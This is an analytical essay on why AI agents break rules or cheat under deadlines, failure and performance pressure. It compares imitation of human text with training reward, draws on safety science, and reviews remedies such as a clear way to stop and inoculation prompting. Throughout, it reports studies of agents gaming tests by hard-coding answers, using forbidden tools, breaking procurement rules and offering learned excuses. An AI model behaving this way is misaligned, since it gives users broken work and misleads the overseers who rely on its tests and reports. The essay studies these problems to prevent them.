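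A direct order had less effect than the deadline. When the employee said they knew about the regulation and had decided to ignore it, GPT-OSS-120B still recommended a certified supplier 67% of the time. If the agents were only obeying the user, the order should have had at least as much effect as the deadline. The deadline seems to have influenced them by making the rule look impractical, and people also find impracticality a more acceptable reason to break a rule than defiance.

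The violations were mostly open. Of the 6,743 non-compliant replies across all the experiments, 96% mentioned the regulation or its penalties. A manager who read the reply would usually learn about the rule, whereas an agent that falsely reports that its tests passed misleads its user.

### What the experiments cannot separate

An agent with a deadline may break a rule because the deadline is worded urgently, because its attempts keep failing, or because it has no permitted way to finish. Most of these experiments combine at least two of those causes.

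| Experiment | Urgent words | Repeated failure | No permitted way to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations | Yes | No | No |
| Forbidden tool (Sehwag and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flights and other conflicts (Jiang and Tang) | Yes | Often | Often |
| Rush order (Okamoto and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes |

The rush order shows that agents don't have to fail repeatedly before they break a rule. The negotiations show that urgent words alone can speed agents up, but those agents had no rule to break. In every experiment here where a deadline clearly led to rule-breaking, the permitted way forward was also either blocked or described in the message as too slow.

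Repeated failure and criticism can make agents cheat more even without a deadline. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave agents 20 small coding tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written specification, much like ImpossibleBench. Three of the five models in the main experiment cheated: GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Together they cheated in 68% of runs without pressure, 86% with repeated failure and criticism, and 67% with a threat of shutdown. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs.

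Ozer and Nti did not plan the analysis that found the increase to 86%. Their registered test combined repeated failure with the shutdown threat, and the combined effect was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Still, the increase fits the "task badness" findings in Qwen, and a general sensitivity to threats would not explain why the most frightening message had no effect.

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) found that agents in simulated economies broke safety rules in 10.1% to 29.5% of cases even when nobody asked or pressured them to. Pressure from another character in the simulation raised the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 13.8% to 26.9%, but the rate for GPT-5.4 was slightly lower with pressure (9.4%) than without it (11.4%). In one setting, every model refused an explicit request to exceed a limit, but several exceeded it when they were only given a target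 for returns.

Performance targets can also lead agents to cut corners, even without a deadline. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested 12 models under strong incentives to meet such targets. The models broke rules at rates ranging from 0% to 62.8%.

### How copying could work

According to the imitation account, agents learn to cut corners from human writing. Before any reinforcement learning, a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. In that text, people facing a deadline sometimes skip a review, make an exception or promise to fix things later. A prompt that mentions a deadline resembles the start of such a passage, so the model becomes more likely to continue it the same way.

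Suppose a worker skips a check in 30% of the passages about an urgent job and in 10% of the passages about a calm one (invented numbers). A model that predicts these passages well will also skip the check three times as often after urgent words, even if it has no clock and no feeling of hurry. This account explains why a deadline can matter even when it exists only as words.

Understanding urgency is different from copying hurried behaviour. Any agent that reads a prompt must have learned from human text what "urgent" means. A careful person also understands the word, but might respond by asking for more time. The imitation account is the stronger claim that the model learned to cut corners along with the word's meaning.

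Human text contains examples of care under time pressure as well as corner-cutting. It includes emergency procedures, accident reports that attribute failures to skipped checks, and stories about people who stay late to finish properly, as some of the London hospital staff did. If such passages were more common than examples of corner-cutting, a deadline should make a model more careful. So we can't predict from imitation alone whether a deadline will make an agent more or less careful.

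### Asking a model to act like a stressed person

One way to test the account is to tell models to act like humans. Ozer and Nti gave seven models short work dilemmas with an honest option and a shortcut, such as marking a failing test as "skipped" so that the results look clean. They had the models answer half of the dilemmas as themselves, and for the other half asked them to assume human impulses, including stress, frustration and a drive for self-preservation.

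As themselves, the models took the shortcut only once in 700 answers. With human impulses, they took it 64 times in 700. They have evidently learned to associate stress with shortcuts, and a prompt can bring this out. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus gave nearly all of the shortcut answers, while four of the other models never chose a shortcut in either version. Even with human impulses, the models chose the honest option in 91% of dilemmas, so they also strongly tend to portray stressed people as honest.

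In the human version, the odds of a shortcut rose by 40% with each step up in pressure, from no pressure to time pressure, an impossible task, repeated failure with criticism, and finally a threat of shutdown. This is a trend across all five levels, so it does not show how much a deadline adds by itself.

The role-play also predicted behaviour poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in 200 role-play dilemmas, but it cheated in 86% of the coding runs. Nobody had asked it to act like a human in the coding runs, and it cheated often even without pressure, so something other than imitating a stressed person must explain most of that cheating.

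The excuses look more clearly copied. When the models chose a shortcut in a dilemma, their answers contained an average of 3.23 of the justifications that criminologists have catalogued in human offenders, compared with 0.02 in honest answers. These included blaming circumstances, claiming to have no choice, and promising to fix the problem later. Ozer and Nti think it likely that models learned these phrases from human text.

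But a model's excuse can come from human text even if its behaviour does not. When they refused a shortcut, DeepSeek and Qwen often gave fear of getting caught as the reason, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Yet in the coding tasks, a note that a human would review every change reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating from 97% to 75% and made no clear difference to DeepSeek's or Qwen's.

### Agents that say they have no time

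Agents often cite lack of time when there is no real deadline. The travel agent cited urgency for a trip that did not exist, and many agents in PropensityBench said they used the forbidden tool because of the pressure in the messages. GPT-4o gave this explanation especially often. These statements show that a model can cite a deadline as a reason for breaking a rule, but not that the deadline caused it to do so, because the model could have chosen the tool for another reason and produced the excuse afterward.

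A model could also copy human ideas about how long work takes, which may be why GPT-5 overestimated its own working time about sixfold in Garikaparthi's test. An agent that made the same error with 20 minutes left would expect a 5-minute check to take 30 minutes, and might skip it. It would then be cutting a corner because it had copied people's time estimates, without having copied any tendency to be careless. Researchers could easily test this by telling some agents how long the check really takes, but Garikaparthi did not study whether wrong estimates lead to shortcuts.

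The evidence is weak for the best-known claim that a model learned to cut corners from people. In late 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, and some suggested that it had learned from human text to work less in December. The developer Rob Lynch reported that the model gave slightly shorter answers when the prompt contained a date in December instead of May. The researcher Ian Arawjo tried to reproduce this and found no significant difference. Length is also a poor measure of laziness, since a shorter answer can be just as complete.

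### When copying and calculating give the same result

Some agents reproduce a well-known human pattern, which might seem like good evidence of imitation. In a study of daycare centres, Gneezy and Rustichini found that more parents came late after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. Okamoto and colleagues found something similar in Gemini 3 Flash, which always chose a certified supplier when the rule required one and mentioned no penalty. When the prompt added a fine of $2,400 and said that getting caught was unlikely, it chose one only 34% of the time.

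A simple calculation would also favor breaking the rule. The uncertified supplier saves $2,400. If "unlikely" means a 20% chance, the expected fine is 0.2 × $2,400 = $480, so breaking the rule saves $1,920 on average. The agent may have made this calculation without copying impatient parents.

Changing the word for the penalty while keeping the amount the same is a better test. With a medium penalty, Gemini chose a certified supplier 64% of the time when the prompt called the penalty a "fine" and 28% when it called it a "charge". This suggests that the word's associations matter. But "surcharge", which also sounds like a price, gave 60%. Each figure comes from at most 25 attempts, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

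Sehwag and colleagues have much stronger evidence that wording matters. They gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names, for example renaming a tool for "forced privilege escalation" as one for "direct log access". Although the tools and warnings stayed the same, average use rose from 46.9% to 64.2%, and OpenAI's o4-mini went from 15.8% to 59.3%. A model might have learned from human text that dangerous things have alarming names, but safety training that mainly taught it to avoid alarming words would have the same effect.

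A conversation can also change what the same words do. Ozer and Nti measured impatience with a standard questionnaire, in which people choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. It estimates a number *k* in the formula

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*),

where *V* is the present value of an amount *A* that arrives after *D* days. At *k* = 0.25, $30 in a week is worth about $10.90 today, so a person would rather have $11 now. The models started out patient, with *k* between 0.0003 and 0.006. A sentence telling them they were under pressure raised *k* 2.8-fold in a new conversation, but 12.6-fold if they had already answered the questions once.

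Ozer and Nti think a model interprets the repeated question as a request for a different answer. If so, much of the apparent impatience is a response to what the user seems to want. Some apparent effects of pressure in other long conversations could have the same cause.

### Training models on text about cheating

A more direct test of imitation would be to change a model's training text. EleutherAI's training on examples of cheating shows that models can learn to cheat by imitation, but it used worked examples of cheating on code, not ordinary writing about people with deadlines.

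Documents that only describe a practice may have less influence. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, because it helps developers find weaknesses in their tests. They hoped this would let the model learn to hack rewards without becoming misaligned in other ways, but the documents did not prevent the wider misalignment. The experiment doesn't test whether reading about cheating makes a model cheat, but it shows that even this many documents can fail to have the intended effect.

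*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a design in which some models first learn facts about a testing environment from documents, while others get them in the prompt. Both groups then go through 500 steps of reinforcement learning on programming problems, with a grader that has a loophole. A stricter grader, which doesn't affect the reward, checks whether the solutions work. This design can show how knowledge of a loophole and reward work together. To test whether models imitate hurried people, the documents would have to show people cutting corners because of deadlines, and a comparison group would need documents about people who kept checking their work.

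### Loopholes found without any human text

Agents that were never trained on text also find loopholes. The boat that circled the same targets is one example. In 2018, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter reported that an agent trained only on the images and score of the video game Q*bert had found a bug that let it collect a huge number of points without moving on to the next level.

In a 2017 project by OpenAI and DeepMind, a simulated robot hand did something closer to gaming a check. People watched short videos of it trying to grasp an object and judged which attempts looked better. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping the object. This resembles an agent that reports success without having done the work, although the robot's training included no reports or excuses to copy.

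So an agent can game a score without copying people. An agent trained with a time limit can also learn to respond to it without human text. If the agent can see how much time is left and gets no reward after time runs out, reinforcement learning will favour whatever scores best in the final moments. A racing robot could learn to throw itself over the finishing line, because falling over afterwards doesn't lower its score.

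These agents could not have responded to a sentence about a deadline, though, because they did not understand language. The examples show that reward can produce shortcuts without imitation, but imitation may still contribute to shortcuts in language models.

### What mixture fits the results?

Rewarding agents for finishing tasks would explain several of the results well. Agents often cheat without a deadline, as on CheatBench, and in PropensityBench offering them power was about as effective as time pressure at getting them to cut corners. An agent that has learned to put finishing first would cut corners whenever the permitted way was blocked.

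Ozer and Nti found that adding one instruction stopped the cheating. It told agents that if a test contradicted the specification, they should follow the specification, leave the test failing and explain the conflict, and that this outcome was acceptable. None of the seven models then cheated in 280 runs, with or without a description of repeated failure. Without the instruction, five of them had cheated in 88% of the matching runs. If stories about desperate workers were causing the behaviour, the description of failure should still have had some effect. The agents seem instead to have been unsure what counted as success, and most had decided it meant passing the tests.

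But reward for finishing doesn't by itself explain why urgent words change an agent's behaviour when the task stays the same. The model must also have learned what urgency implies, and it learned at least that from people. Human associations may themselves make cheating more likely, since the emotional part of the "task badness" direction influenced Qwen's cheating more than the part about the task.

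Training on human ratings could also make a model respond to deadlines. If people who say they are in a hurry prefer quick answers and dislike refusals, a model will learn to answer them quickly and refuse them less often. It would then respond to urgency because it was rewarded for doing so, although the reward came from hurried people.

Agents probably learn what a deadline means, and most of their excuses for cutting corners, from human text, while most of their tendency to cut corners comes from being trained to finish tasks and please users. A deadline then makes stopping look like a worse outcome, and it has the largest effect when the agent has run out of permitted options. This explanation is tentative because the deadline experiments used models that were already trained and did not vary their training.

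A better test would compare one model before and after reinforcement learning. Both versions would face the same blocked task with the same number of turns, and with either urgent or neutral messages. If the habit comes mainly from human text, the version from before reinforcement learning should already break the rule more often after urgent messages. If it comes mainly from reward, the difference between urgent and neutral messages should be small at first and grow with training, as the influence of beliefs about the grader did in o3.

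## Which parts of the comparison with human operators survive?

The objection concludes that if reward for finishing tasks and pleasing users explains most of agents' shortcuts, the comparison with human operators is misleading because the causes differ. One reply is that safety researchers already apply the same ideas to organisations, which have no feelings.

### Organisations have no feelings either

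Hollnagel finds the efficiency–thoroughness trade-off at every level of an organisation, from top management to daily operations. He lists individuals' everyday sayings and also collective rules, such as meeting production targets, cutting unnecessary costs and reducing redundancy. Another collective rule is the double bind, in which official policy puts safety first while the rest of the job puts output first. A company that drops a second inspection of the same part makes much the same trade-off as the doctor who reads only headings, even though a company cannot feel hurried or tired. If AI agents lack these feelings too, that alone doesn't defeat the comparison with human operators.

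One could reply that organisations consist of people who do feel these things. Whoever decided to drop the inspection may have been working late with a budget to balance, so the company's shortcut may have been a stressed person's shortcut. Hollnagel's 2009 book gives this some support, since it derives the trade-off in organisations from the trade-off in people.

But the book traces the trade-off to people's flexibility and intelligence, which agents also have to some degree, rather than to strain. Some organisational shortcuts, like the 48-minute standard in the simplified bank example, also continue when nobody is under strain.

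The rejoinder shows that a company is an imperfect example of a system without feelings. The simulations by Payne and colleagues are a better example because they involved no people. The thorough method still did worse than a shortcut when the number of operations was limited.

### How work drifts towards an accident

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, proposed a model of how organisations come to cut corners. In this model, each way of doing a job is a point in a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the work costs so much that the company fails; beyond the second, the staff will not accept the workload; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe.

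1. Rules never settle every detail, so people vary how they work. Rasmussen compares this variation to the random movement of gas molecules.
2. Management pushes the work towards lower costs.
3. The staff discover which methods take less effort and move towards those.
4. Both pushes lead towards the third boundary. Unless something pushes back, the work will probably reach it and may cross it.

Safety campaigns can push back, but only for as long as they continue.

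People may not notice the drift, because hazardous workplaces have several layers of protection and removing one usually has no visible effect. Suppose a process produces one dangerous error a week, and three independent checks each miss 10% of errors. One error in 1,000 gets past all three, causing an accident about every 19 years. If somebody drops one check, the rate rises to one in 100, or an accident about every two years. But there is still a 59% chance of no accident in the first year, in which case the change will look harmless. Someone in another department may then drop a second check for equally good local reasons.

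Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different parts of the shipping company each tried to save money or time, and none of them could easily see how their decisions combined. Rasmussen also cites the accidents at Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl. These cases show how drift can lead to disaster, but not how often it does, because investigators rarely study companies that drifted in the same way and had no accident.

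The model of human operators fits reinforcement learning well. An agent's attempts vary at random, training reinforces the ones that score higher, and a length penalty favours those that use fewer tokens. Nothing in training counters this if the grader does not measure the harm. The main difference is the source of the pressure to save effort. Staff would still like an easier day after their manager stops demanding savings, but an agent may work too much if its developer removes the length penalty.

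### Operators as controllers

Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* builds on Rasmussen's work and treats operators as controllers. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out the basic loop. A controller acts on a process, receives feedback, uses it to update a picture of the process, and chooses the next action from that picture. The doctor and the coding agent from the start both fit this description:

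| | Doctor reading scan results | Agent repairing a plugin |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The patient's illness and care | The plugin running in the real program |
| Goals | Treat this patient and have time for others | Stop the plugin hanging and finish the request |
| Feedback | The heading of the report | A test against a mock client |
| Picture of the process | The heading covers everything that needs action | The plugin will start normally |
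| What the feedback left out | Incidental findings | The services the plugin depends on |

In both cases, better feedback would have corrected the doctor's or the agent's understanding of the situation, whatever led them to proceed without it. This helps in choosing a remedy. But a feedback loop is so general that it also describes a thermostat, so the fact that it describes both cases is not evidence that the two shortcuts have similar causes.

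Agents also fit the control loop less well than older machines do. An agent's rules come from training, so engineers can't read them in its design as they can with an ordinary controller. For this reason, *RL-STPA* (2026) has to reinterpret the steps of Leveson's hazard analysis method to adapt it to reinforcement learning.

Leveson argues that operators learn the limits of safe behaviour partly by occasionally crossing them, and that good systems let them do this without disaster. A released agent may learn from a mistake within a run, but it does not carry the lesson into later runs unless the harness saves it or the developer uses it in training.

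### Taking the comparison apart

| Part of the comparison | Does it hold for agents? |
|---|---|
| Conflicting goals | Yes |
| Limited resources | Yes |
| Quick reward for speed, with late or unseen harm | Yes, mainly in training |
| Saving effort | In altered form |
| Drift through uncorrected success | In altered form |
| Warning signs that others can see | Mostly not |
| Variation between individuals | Between models, but much less between copies |

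**Conflicting goals.** An agent's instructions and training can conflict whether or not it wants anything. The purchasing assistant that had to get toner quickly while obeying a rule that slowed it down was in much the same position as an employee given conflicting demands. Managers are usually advised to say which goal comes first, and this can also work for agents. In Ozer and Nti's coding tasks, one such instruction stopped the cheating.

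Agents, like human operators, have limited resources, since tokens, money and room in the context window run out just as time does. Shortages are often easier to relieve for agents, because a company can start ten more copies of an agent in moments but may need months to hire a nurse. A limit also can't make an agent hurry unless the agent knows about it.

**Quick reward and late harm.** The saw operator saved a few seconds on every cut, and the injury came three months later. In training, the score usually comes at the end of an attempt, so later harm doesn't affect it. For example, if a developer scores each request separately, leaving broken code behind doesn't lower the model's score as long as the code passes the current tests, even though it makes later requests more likely to fail. People can at least hear about late harm through complaints or accidents, though the doctor with the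 scan reports might never have heard.

People generally prefer easier ways of working, even when nobody rewards them for saving effort. Agents seem to get most of their tendency to save effort from training and settings, and without these they often do more work than a task needs.

**Drift through uncorrected success.** The saw operator grew more confident in an unsafe method with every safe cut. An agent with fixed weights starts its 1,500th run with the same habits as its first, unless the harness carries over notes. But drift can happen during training, when a cheat that succeeds becomes more likely to be repeated.

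Drift can also happen among the people who use agents. Someone who has approved 1,500 good pieces of code may stop reading them carefully. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a hypothetical AI company that uses coding agents internally. They concluded that ordinary variation in daily work could gradually make safeguards less well matched to the risk and less independent of one another. They also noted that code review evaluates one change at a time and can miss the combined effect of many changes. They worked from public documents, so they identified possible hazards but did not observe drift.

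**Warning signs.** A nurse at the end of a long shift may look exhausted, and a colleague can offer to take over. An agent's tone is a much less reliable sign than a nurse's appearance, because Anthropic found that steering Claude towards desperation could increase cheating without any emotional language in its output. Measuring the agent's internal state only partly makes up for this, since an alarm based on the level of "task badness" in Qwen would often be false. But the harness can record every command an agent runs, which gives a reviewer far more to check than a nurse's expression does.

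At the spine centre, six doctors who thought they were following the same procedure had developed different habits. Cheating rates on Gray Swan's tracker also differ greatly between agents built on different models. But copies of one model start with the same dispositions and differ only because of their instructions, histories and chance.

### Shared faults and removable habits

This lack of variation matters most when one copy checks another's work. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of errors get past both. But if the reviewers are copies of one model with a shared blind spot that covers 8% of errors, adding the second reviewer only reduces the share missed from 10% to just over 8%, even if their other mistakes are independent.

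People can share a fault, for example when they learn the same bad rule, but nobody can copy a person, habits included, thousands of times. Because a widely used model is copied this way, a rare fault in it can appear in many places on the same day. A correction can spread just as fast. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting, the change reached most users, and so did its reversal.

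Developers can also retrain a model to remove a bad habit, whereas a hospital cannot return a nurse to how they were before they learned one. But it is hard to confirm that the habit has gone, because a model may stop showing it in tests and still show it elsewhere.

### Why limits on working hours do not transfer

Trials with resident doctors, who are qualified but still training in a speciality, show that shorter shifts are not a simple fix for any corner-cutting that tiredness causes.

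The FIRST trial randomly assigned 117 US surgical training programmes to the standard limits on working hours or to flexible rules with no maximum shift length or minimum time off between shifts. Among 138,691 patients, 9.1% died or had serious complications under the flexible rules, compared with 9.0% under the standard ones. Doctors under the standard rules were more likely to report leaving during an operation (13.2% against 7.0%) or handing over patients with unresolved problems (46.3% against 32.0%).

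The iCOMPARE trial tested similar rules in 63 internal medicine programmes. The share of patients who died within 30 days fell from 12.6% to 12.5% under the flexible rules and from 12.7% to 12.2% under the standard ones. The flexible rules met the trial's criterion for "not worse", which allowed a difference of up to 1 percentage point. But the upper limit of the estimate was 0.93 points, so the trial could not rule out nearly one extra death per 100 patients under the flexible rules.

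Neither result means that tiredness is harmless. As AHRQ PSNet explains, the flexible rules in FIRST still essentially capped work at 80 hours a week, so the trial did not compare exhausted doctors with well-rested ones. The researchers took the result as support for flexible rules, while an accompanying editorial argued that it was evidence that the stricter rules were safe and that there was no compelling reason to abandon them.

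*Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (2020) describes a third trial, ROSTERS, in children's intensive care. Shifts of 16 hours or less replaced shifts of 24 hours or more, and serious errors by residents rose from 79.0 to 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days. But each resident also had more patients, 8.8 on average instead of 6.7. After adjustment for this, the shorter shifts were no longer associated with more errors.

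The adjustment is less reliable than the randomised comparison, because hospitals with heavier workloads may differ in other ways. But the same explanation fits an earlier study, which kept the workload constant in one hospital and found 36% fewer errors without 24-hour shifts, according to Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers*. Rest therefore seems to help if a hospital also has enough staff to cover the work.

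An agent gains nothing from time off, so limiting its hours would not help. The nearest equivalent is a context reset, which also requires a handover but works by changing the text the agent reads rather than by letting it recover.

### Permission to stop

Letting whoever sees a problem stop the work is a remedy that does transfer to agents. Leveson's book gives the example of aircraft carriers, where even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing but can't approve a dangerous one. Agents can have the same authority, and in ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 cheated much less when it had a clear way to stop. This can work even if no one knows whether strain, reward or habit would otherwise have led to a shortcut.

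The carrier rule works because a plane that aborts a landing can usually fly to safety, but aborting is sometimes dangerous. At busy city airports, planes that aborted a landing have come too close to others taking off from a crossing runway. Similarly, an agent that stops halfway through converting a database may leave it unusable. The agent needs a way to stop safely, such as working on a copy that replaces the original only once the work is complete.

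In public documents, Carlucci and colleagues found a named authority at the company level that could expand a model's use, but none that could restrict it. An authority that can restrict use may exist without appearing in those documents.

### Changing what training rewards

Leveson writes that "operator behavior is a product of the environment in which it occurs" and that changing the environment works much better than reward and punishment. This contrast is less sharp for AI agents because reward in training changes a model's dispositions directly, whereas a bonus gives a person a reason to act differently. But an agent's environment still matters. Muse Spark's cheating rate more than doubled when researchers changed only its harness.

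Developers can include later harm in the reward. Suppose a check raises the chance of success by 0.01 on the current request and by 0.03 on the next, and the tokens it uses reduce the score by 0.02. The check lowers the reward by 0.01 if developers score each request separately, but raises it by 0.02 if they score both together. However, scoring longer chains of requests takes more computing and makes it harder to tell which action deserves the credit.

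Developers can also reduce the penalty for tokens that an agent uses for checking. If tokens used to run tests carried no penalty, the same check would be worth running even when each request was scored separately. But the model might then run pointless tests or label other work as testing, so the developer would have to judge which checks were useful.

Giving credit for stopping honestly is another option, but too much credit can teach a model to give up. In the earlier example, token use lowers the score by 0.20 for an honest attempt and by 0.01 for a report. If an honest report earns 0.3, trying first is better than stopping immediately when the attempt has more than about a 28% chance of success. If the report earns 0.6, that threshold rises to about 49%. A developer can limit this risk by including many solvable tasks and giving credit only when the reported problem is real.

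### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting is a stranger remedy, for useful training examples that also contain a bad habit. Before training, developers add an instruction that asks for the habit, and they leave that instruction out when people use the model. The model tends to associate the habit with the instruction and to show it much less when the instruction is absent.

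*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Ordinary training taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

They suggest that the instruction makes the habit less surprising, which leaves training less to change. Training pushes the model towards a single token in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. If a model gives a cheating answer a probability of 0.02 without the instruction and 0.80 with it (invented numbers), the push falls from 0.98 to 0.20.

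In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper on the same idea, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. They added instructions asking for programs that worked only on that test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training, even though every training example was a cheat. Unrelated instructions worked much worse. The method also reduced sycophancy, toxicity and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

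The effect depends heavily on the instruction's wording. In the sycophancy experiment, an instruction to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct became much less effective when "behave" was replaced with "respond". Tan and colleagues reduced broad misalignment with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which targets malice rather than reward hacking, but models trained with it on examples of reward hacking still hacked rewards. Wichers and colleagues also found signs that the protection weakens with longer training, and two of their six models became more likely to follow requests for the bad behaviour.

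Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, examined what happens when someone later asks for the habit. They compared an English instruction with a new token that stood for the habit. They removed the token after training so that no user could type it. Both methods also used clean examples. The table shows how often the models hard-coded answers to new programming problems.

| Model | No inoculation, not asked to cheat | English instruction, not asked | English instruction, asked | Removed token, asked |
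|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.3% | 4.9% | 75.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.5% | 5.3% | 80.1% | 73.7% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 87.1% | 5.7% | 80.9% | 10.4% |

English inoculation almost eliminated unrequested hard-coding, but the models could still hard-code on request. The removed token helped Qwen and OLMo. Gemma's result is less informative because the model hard-coded 96.9% of the time on request even before this training. The removed token did not prevent sycophancy or harassment.

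Africa and Holmes conclude that removing the token hides the habit rather than deleting it. A method that directs bad examples into separate weights and then deletes those weights left less hard-coding, but Gemma then wrote correct programs only 32.3% of the time, compared with 62.8% when the token was removed.

A model's hidden habit of cheating could matter for hurried users. In one of their instructions, Wichers and colleagues told the model to make the test pass even without a general solution. A user facing a deadline might write something similar without meaning to ask for a cheat. These experiments did not test whether ordinary urgent requests bring the habit back.

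Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. But both 2025 papers tested it only on training by example. Africa and Holmes cite later work in which it only partly prevented reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

### Treating agents as people

In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that variation in how people work is indispensable, because instructions never foresee every situation and people have to fill the gaps. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, hidden software forced the aircraft into a dive that the pilots' training had not prepared them for. Hollnagel and Dekker warn against treating people as machine parts, a view in which variation is a defect that training, procedures and automation should remove.

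People sometimes make the mistake of treating agents as human. The name "context anxiety" covers several behaviours that may have different causes, and the theory that GPT-4 slowed down for December rested on very little evidence. A human word is harmless if it only labels a behaviour, but it is misleading when someone assumes that the behaviour also has the human cause or remedy, for example that an "anxious" agent needs reassurance. It is still better to test such a remedy than to rule it out, since the suggestion to tell Sonnet 4.5 that more context would be available was sensible and resembled reassurance.

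Hollnagel and Dekker's point about variation partly applies to agents. The same flexibility may let an agent work around a missing file, which is useful, and a security restriction, which is dangerous. They also describe an imaginary worker whom designers rely on to be compliant most of the time and creative when necessary. Companies often expect the same of an agent without telling it which restrictions it may work around.

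Hollnagel and Dekker recommend finding out why people depart from procedures by asking them what obstacles they face. This works less well with agents, whose explanations may be excuses learned from human text. But unlike a nurse, an agent restarted from the same point doesn't remember earlier attempts, so researchers can restart it many times, change one obstacle, and count how often it takes the shortcut.
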